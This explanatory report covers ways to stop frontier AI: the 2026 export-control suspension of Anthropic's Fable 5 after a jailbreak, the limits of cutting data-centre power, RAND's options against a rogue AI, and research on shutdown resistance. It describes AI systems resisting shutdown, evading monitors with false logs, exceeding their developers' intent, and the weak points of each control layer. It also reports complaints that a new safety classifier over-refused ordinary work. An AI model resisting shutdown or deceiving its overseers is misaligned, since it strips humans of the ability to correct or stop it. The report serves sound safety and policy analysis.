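Both models became unavailable in Anthropic's apps, on the cloud platforms that resell them, and through Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, where the model had been available for three days (GitHub, 2026). Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, kept working, so most customers could switch to one of those. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model first had to find every tool that called it.

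Users moving to older models after the suspension may have strained those models. Anthropic's status log, as copied by IsDown (2026), records elevated errors on Opus 4.8 about 75 minutes after the suspension notice. This is weak evidence, because the log also shows errors on several models in the days before.

The suspension had few documented harmful effects. Gartner (2026) attributes the limited immediate impact to timing, since Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Few organisations had had time to build anything important on it. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have been much more disruptive, and officials might have hesitated longer before issuing it.

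The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems overstated, since Legion still had the models it had used before June 9 and its competitors lost Fable 5 at the same time. Legion argues more plausibly that a company in such a fast-moving field can't recover the time lost during a suspension.

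The suspension also disrupted security work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive research. The order was meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it took away a tool that defenders used to prevent them, including Glasswing partners the government had approved.

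The order also damaged confidence abroad. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a complaint that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. The administration had been promoting the dependence on American AI that now worried them. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a federal programme, created in July 2025, to sell allies ready-made packages of American chips, tools and models.

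### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

The first concession came on June 26 and covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version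 with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because they could check a list of partners but not hundreds of millions of members of the public.

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter gave three undertakings by Anthropic as the basis for the decision:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
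- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. The commitment about future models matters most because it gives the government a role in releases that the June 12 letter did not mention.

Anthropic published a longer list that mixes new offers with existing work. The company will let government evaluators test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, before release. It will also notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

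Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, and the cloud companies followed. Anthropic says a new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Subscribers also objected to new usage limits, though Anthropic has not linked those limits to the order.

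### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence. He said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

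Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found several vulnerabilities this way and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed that the government's response was disproportionate and said that defenders routinely ask AI such questions.

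Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its comparison is specific, and other companies could check it on their own models. The government has published nothing comparable. The official was describing Mythos's full capabilities, but the dispute was about how much of them the jailbreak had unlocked. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, the jailbreak probably unlocked very little.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily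 strong. Both accounts could be true, since the centre may have reached this view after June 12, but the conflict between them makes the missing evaluation harder to excuse.

Still, officials had known about the report for only a day and couldn't yet tell whether the technique would give access to more dangerous abilities. Pausing a model that had been public for three days was also a precaution that would cause fairly little disruption. This is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for an eighteen-day ban without published criteria for ending it, especially as Anthropic could address the specific report with a new classifier.

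The jailbreak was probably not the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Critics suspected a different motive, because the administration had earlier that year ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by celebrating the order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic.

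Anthropic's publicity had also made the order easier to defend. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's view that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon in press releases should expect a government to believe it.

### Export control as an off-switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally require. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

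Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using that regulation to restrict every foreign person in every country. It is also hard to see how a risk of diversion to Chinese intelligence justifies cutting off the British government's testers.

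It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. Its supporters evidently thought existing law didn't cover it.

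Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He argues that weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but that controlling weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use items such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from the rest. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the policy argument.

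Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, noting that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. The essay also considers a further argument for the government, that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on large numbers of its answers. It replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a conversation with Fable 5 shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could laboriously copy some of its abilities.

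On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House objected to the procedure, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act and what criteria it would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said a letter of this kind didn't need one. In the department's defence, Just Security (2026) observes that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private directives to single companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

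Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, before any court had ruled on these questions, and the withdrawal may have left a judge with little to decide. The order still influenced other companies. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this under an officially voluntary framework. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

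## Cutting the power to a data centre

The most powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single place to cut their power. This complicates the common intuition, which President Trump expressed in remarks quoted by Axios, that we "always have something to stop them". Still, cutting the electricity seems not to need the developer's cooperation. Fable 5 went offline within hours because Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter, whereas accelerators stop when they lose power, whatever the developer or the AI system is trying to do.

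A white paper by Colgan and colleagues, released by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on October 28, 2026, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut power to a data centre quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting a building off from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that a shutdown would be harder and slower than many experts assume.

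The white paper covers only American domestic authority, and only the buildings where finished frontier models run. It leaves out international coordination, model-level controls and general grid security. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, although Colgan and colleagues say that some agents seem able to move to almost any device.

That last remark probably overstates how easily agents can move. The program that directs an agent is small and can run on nearly any computer, but a frontier model needs a cluster of accelerators. An agent that has moved its program to a laptop abroad still stops when someone shuts down the model it calls, unless it can switch to another model.

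### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues place a power cut last in a series of escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's behaviour | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from the network voluntarily, or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
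| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
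| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside American jurisdiction |

The developer and the deploying company can study what an AI system is doing. A data-centre operator mostly sees a customer and an electricity bill, and a utility sees only the building. If the operator or the utility has to decide whether to cut the power, the decision therefore falls to people who know less about the AI and whose switches affect more bystanders.

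Cutting the power is the last step and matters only if the earlier ones fail. According to Colgan and colleagues, this could happen in four ways. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system might be compromised, with its credentials and monitoring used against the people who rely on them. Or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

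These failures may have a common cause. A capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or interfere with the computers that would carry out the order. Suppose each of the first five rungs has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. If one deceptive system could cause all of them, the chance could be as high as one in ten. So far, the signs of trouble that Colgan and colleagues cite concern only the first two rungs.

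### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues describe a moderately capable system on hardware that investigators can identify. They don't base their case on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in such an emergency.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses the closed weights of a frontier model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space and power. The licence gives the frontier model's developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

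Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. Then it starts extracting payments presented as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent sends it false logs.

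At this point monitoring has failed, revoking the known credentials would not be enough, and the developer has no switch. The next party that could act is the data-centre operator. It controls both the grid connection and the backup supply, and could probably turn off the firm's machines without affecting other customers. But the operator sees a paying customer whose records look normal, and it could be sued if it turned off the machines by mistake. A court order would protect the operator, but the agent would keep taking money until the court granted one.

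The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. A mid-sized firm could easily fall below the revenue threshold, and the developer could not stop the agent even if ordered to.

The scenario depends on the agent's ability falling within a fairly narrow range. It must be able to break into hundreds of organisations but unable to run itself on any of their computers. This is possible, since most hospitals and utilities don't have spare clusters of accelerators. But a somewhat more capable agent might find an organisation that does, or rent machines with the money it has extracted, and a power cut would then stop only one of its copies.

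Even after a successful power cut, the agent's credentials would remain valid at every organisation it had entered, and any ordinary software it had left behind could keep running. The cut would give defenders time to find the credentials and software.

### Finding the hardware

The white paper identifies five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

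Officials will soon have better records of the largest sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has drafted rules that would make data centres register their owners and operators. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the proposed threshold as 50 megawatts (MW) for sites connected to high-voltage lines. In an emergency, officials could at least use the register to find out whom to call.

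A register designed to protect the grid would not cover most of the places where a finished model could run. A server with eight modern accelerators draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a site could hold more than 3,000 such servers and still fall below the threshold. The register does not need to list smaller sites to protect the grid, but one of them would be enough for the agent in the scenario.

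A government can also know where the machines are without knowing who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It found that identifying the attacker was key to shaping the international response. A government that mistook a foreign intelligence operation for a runaway agent, or the reverse, might cut the power to the wrong building or threaten the wrong country.

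### Data centres that lost the grid

Data centres have backup power because even a brief interruption can crash their computers. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that batteries take over instantly when the voltage drops. They power the building through a short disturbance, or until a generator starts if the grid stays down. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel connected to a diesel engine that starts before the wheel slows too much.

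Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Grid officials have described three such events in Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated.

On July 10, 2024, a piece of lightning-protection equipment failed on a transmission line, and the line's automatic attempts to restart caused six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. NERC found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them. In many cases, the controls were set to keep the data centres on backup power after repeated disturbances until staff switched them back. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

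A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers much of the eastern United States, puts its size at about 1,500 MW. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as putting it higher, at 1,800 MW.

The largest was on July 22, 2026, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. A cable came loose on a transmission line at 7:56 a.m., apparently because someone had not properly tightened the bolts on a connection. The line shut down as it should have, but data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. According to Wharton, the data centres that disconnected had been drawing about 3,800 MW in total, nearly 4 percent of the demand PJM was serving.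 They returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

Power Magazine calls this kind of transfer to backup power "a clean success" from inside the building, because the equipment did what its owners had set it to do. Anyone hoping to stop an AI system by cutting its grid supply therefore faces equipment that the data centre's owner has already bought to defeat a power cut, and that works automatically on a very large scale.

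However, these events do not show how long a data centre could run without the grid. The data centres disconnected themselves from a grid that was still working, and the longest documented disconnection lasted hours. Generators need fuel, so a long enough disconnection would stop any site that ran out. But this is a slow way to stop software, and an agent that learned of the disconnection would have until the fuel ran out to react.

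A sudden cut also affects the grid. When a large amount of demand disappears, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and frequency and voltage rise. NERC's chief engineer compared the effect to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. In July, PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. A planned disconnection should be gentler because operators could reduce generation first. NERC warns that restoring a large amount of demand too quickly could unbalance the grid again.

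Some new data centres may not use the grid at all. Haq (2026) reports in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* that by October developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, largely to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. That is more than the roughly 100 gigawatts the whole PJM region was using just before the July disturbance, though developers often propose far more than they build, so the amount built may be much smaller. A utility cannot cut off a site that generates all its own power, so officials would have to deal with whoever runs the plant, which may be the data-centre company itself.

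### Who may order a disconnection

In the United States, state governments regulate the service that utilities provide to customers, while the federal government regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. Neither level of government normally has to decide whether a customer's software is too dangerous to receive power.

Recent disputes over electricity shortages show how limited these powers are. In August 2026, PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a procedure that would make data centres switch to their own generators before a shortage affected households. But PJM said it did not currently have the authority to curtail their power and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. If PJM can't curtail data centres on its own during a shortage, it seems unlikely that it could do so because of a dispute over an AI agent.

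The federal government has been somewhat more assertive. During a July heatwave, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Like PJM's proposal, this measure aims to keep the computers running without the grid. Officials are gaining practice at moving data centres onto generators, but this would not stop an AI system.

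On July 16 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable reliability standards for data centres by the end of 2026, and PJM expects requirements on how data centres handle voltage disturbances to follow in 2027. Those requirements should stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid over minor faults, but they are not designed to let anyone turn the computers off.

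Legal uncertainty causes delay because a utility that receives an unusual order will want to know whether the official may issue it and who pays if it is a mistake. Colgan and colleagues may somewhat overstate this obstacle, because companies sometimes obey an order before contesting it, as Anthropic did in June. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and was switching off its own product, whereas a utility would be switching off someone else's and could not check the claims about software behind the order.

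### RAND's options for an AI that has spread

The Brown white paper leaves out systems that can quickly move elsewhere. Vermeer (2025) considers the extreme version of that problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which RAND published in November 2025. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the US government. The paper examines three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people put forward "these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

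The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear weapons detonated in space would send out pulses meant to disable electronics, communications and power systems on the ground. Vermeer doubts this would reliably disable the AI, because buildings and modern equipment provide some protection and nobody can know the real effect without trying it. Affecting the whole world would probably take hundreds of detonations. These would do enormous damage to power grids and other essential services, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. The AI might also recover better than the people fighting it. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

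People could shut down the global internet to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. This would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential infrastructure. Vermeer doubts that one country could do it, since the internet has many redundant routes and much of it belongs to companies outside the United States. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, and a capable AI might find routes that people don't normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

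A more targeted option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and remove the rogue AI's copies. These would do less damage to infrastructure, but they could also get out of control. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, although its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

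The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies change that last assessment a little. They suggest that AI systems now have much of the hacking ability a hunter would need. But the systems that broke in had gone beyond what their developers intended, which is less encouraging for keeping a hunter under control.

Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the three options, but concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably once an AI has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries in advance, because coordinated local and national responses could replace some of the drastic actions that a single country might otherwise take. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most. He acknowledges that these judgements are preliminary, and they cover only options with global reach. He deliberately leaves out cutting power to data centres, but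 notes that where the targets are known, doing so for a cluster or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

### How strong a safeguard is it?

The best argument for cutting the power as a safeguard is that computers need electricity however intelligent the AI running on them is. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: power generation and distribution, data centres, networks, robots and production. He argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can build safeguards on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Among other measures, he proposes a rapid physical shutdown for energy infrastructure that remains under human control.

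This is compatible with the white paper's pessimism, because Gruetzemacher describes a safeguard that someone could build, while Colgan and colleagues describe the arrangements that exist now. But a better switch would not solve every problem they raise. Even if a physical switch is immune to hacking, false logs can still deceive its operator.

The effect of cutting the power also depends on who does it. A data-centre operator can turn off the machines, even those running on batteries or generators. A utility can cut only the outside supply, which the building's owner has already prepared to do without. The operator's switch is therefore a fairly strong safeguard against an AI in one known building, while cutting the grid connection is a weak one. People who call electricity the final safeguard usually seem to be imagining the operator's switch. But in the emergencies where that switch matters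 most, the operator may be unwilling or compromised, and officials may be able to cut only the grid supply.

Power cuts also become much less useful as an AI spreads. Cutting the power to one building stops a system if every copy is there, but if the copies are spread across a hundred buildings in twenty countries, each cut removes about one percent of them and may alert the rest. The developer would not be able to shut down such a widely spread system either, so a power cut adds little protection in the case that worries people most. It adds the most in cases like the white paper's scenario, where the developer cannot act but the hardware is in one place.

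If an AI had spread more widely, officials could cut power to whole regions. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power infrastructure in his most severe class of responses, in which decision-makers accept catastrophic harm to prevent an existential outcome. He warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. A government might reasonably refuse to cut power on uncertain evidence, and an AI that caused only moderate damage would never justify it.

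Responders would also have to remove the threat before restoring power. During a regional blackout, they would be searching for dormant copies of the AI while hospitals and water systems needed electricity, and the pressure to reconnect would grow by the hour.

Gruetzemacher proposes making society better able to withstand such measures, so that leaders are more willing to use them when necessary. His priorities include food, medicines and redundant power infrastructure. Extra power capacity would protect hospitals during a shutdown, but it would also make data centres harder to stop if they could draw on it.

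## Systems that might resist shutdown

Most of the measures described so far work only if the AI does nothing to prevent them, as when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. An agent that could influence the people or computers responsible for stopping it would be much harder to switch off. Some researchers have argued since at least 2008 that many agents would have a reason to resist shutdown.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

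*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why an AI system might resist shutdown: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch makes success more likely. The robot can reach this conclusion without fearing death if it has a goal and enough intelligence to see the obstacle. The same reasoning applies to a machine told to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps.

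The argument applies only to agents that know people can stop them and are able to interfere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts them with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which almost certainly doesn't know it has an off-switch and couldn't reach it anyway. When Thornley writes of an agent "wanting" something, he means only that it acts as if it does.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals. Staying switched on helps an agent fetch coffee, but it may conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. Without knowing an agent's goals and their relative weights, nobody can conclude that it will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad mainly disputes the stronger claim that agents would resist even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Much milder resistance would still matter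 for containment, because an off-switch is less effective if the agent puts off stopping until it has finished its job.

Mathematical versions of the argument have a similar weakness. Thorstad describes a 2023 proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training determines an agent's behaviour only in situations it has already met. In a new situation, every set of goals consistent with the training is then equally likely. Because an agent can shut down in one way but continue in many, most of those sets favour continuing. Thorstad replies that models do apply what they learn to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, about an earlier proof, that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would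 favour. These objections seem right. The coffee argument gives a good reason to test for resistance, but it doesn't show how common resistance will be.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would make a machine leave its off-switch alone. In their model, a machine is considering an action that has some value U to a human. The machine's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three choices:

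- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the machine off.

If the machine doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is then worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, and

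E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse on average than either alternative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the machine information about U without any penalty for waiting.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05.

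| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 | 8.5 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time | 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 | 8.45 |

If the judge never errs, waiting for the judge's decision is worth 1 point more to the machine than acting. If the judge errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.05 points less than acting, so the machine acts. Of that 1.05-point drop, 0.95 comes from the judge blocking good actions and only 0.1 from letting bad ones through. Waiting and acting are worth the same when the judge errs about 9.5 percent of the time.

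A less confident machine would defer to a much less reliable judge. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, acting would be worth 4 and waiting for the same judge 6.8, and the machine would wait for any judge who erred less than a third of the time. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, even for a perfect judge, and will bypass a judge who might wrongly stop an action it considers good.

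Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ measures how strongly that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is therefore attractive when the machine is very uncertain and the human responds to what is at stake. If the human's choices have nothing to do with U, the first term is zero and the machine has no reason to preserve its off-switch. Sometimes the machine should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch.

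Designers can't simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly. Its choices get worse as the number of available actions grows, so deference probably harms performance most in the complicated jobs for which people most want to use AI.

The model also covers only one decision and assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the human. If there were other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfect, the machine will leave the switch alone only if the machine is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. In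 that setting, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

The biggest assumption here is that the machine already aims at what is best for the human. If training has given it some other aim, the human's decision provides no information relevant to that aim.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley begins from the possibility that developers won't manage to give agents the right aims. He asks whether they could at least build an agent that does three things:

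- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that it is difficult to design a useful agent that won't try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Under fairly ordinary conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. An agent with no preference would do neither, but Thornley shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and working for another hour. If the hour's work becomes slightly more valuable, the agent will prefer to continue.

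His remaining theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later. Agents need this patience to carry out long projects, which require accepting losses now for benefits later. This is worrying for developers, who are trying to build agents that can work on longer and longer tasks.

Thornley wants the theorems to guide engineers. To be sure an agent will leave the button alone, they must make it violate at least one of the conditions, and he finds no obvious candidate. One later attempt, which Thorstad describes, trains agents to have preferences only between outcomes that take the same length of time. Such an agent cares how well it does in two minutes or in five, but not which of the two it gets. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents of this kind that did nearly as well as possible by the researchers'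 own measures, though the agents' task was only to collect coins on small grids.

Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent can collect every coin only if it first lengthens the game. An ordinary agent always lengthens it, but an agent trained to be neutral about length does so only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. That would be a serious handicap in a commercial assistant, though perhaps an acceptable one in a system that could do great damage.

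Thorstad also questions whether the theorems describe what happens when a person asks an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent that cares even moderately about people should respond to it. This is a fair criticism of treating the theorems as a forecast. But people want an off-switch partly in case training goes wrong, so its design shouldn't depend on the agent caring enough about people to comply.

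### Giving an AI the goal of shutting down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers would block shutdown with obstacles that only a dangerous ability could overcome, and remove them once the AI had done useful work. For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. An AI that could break the codes would open the safe and switch itself off, while one that couldn't would do the work so that the developers would open it.

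This arrangement works as a tripwire that the AI is trying to set off. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is much easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to make sure it had succeeded, whereas one that has shut down can't do anything more.

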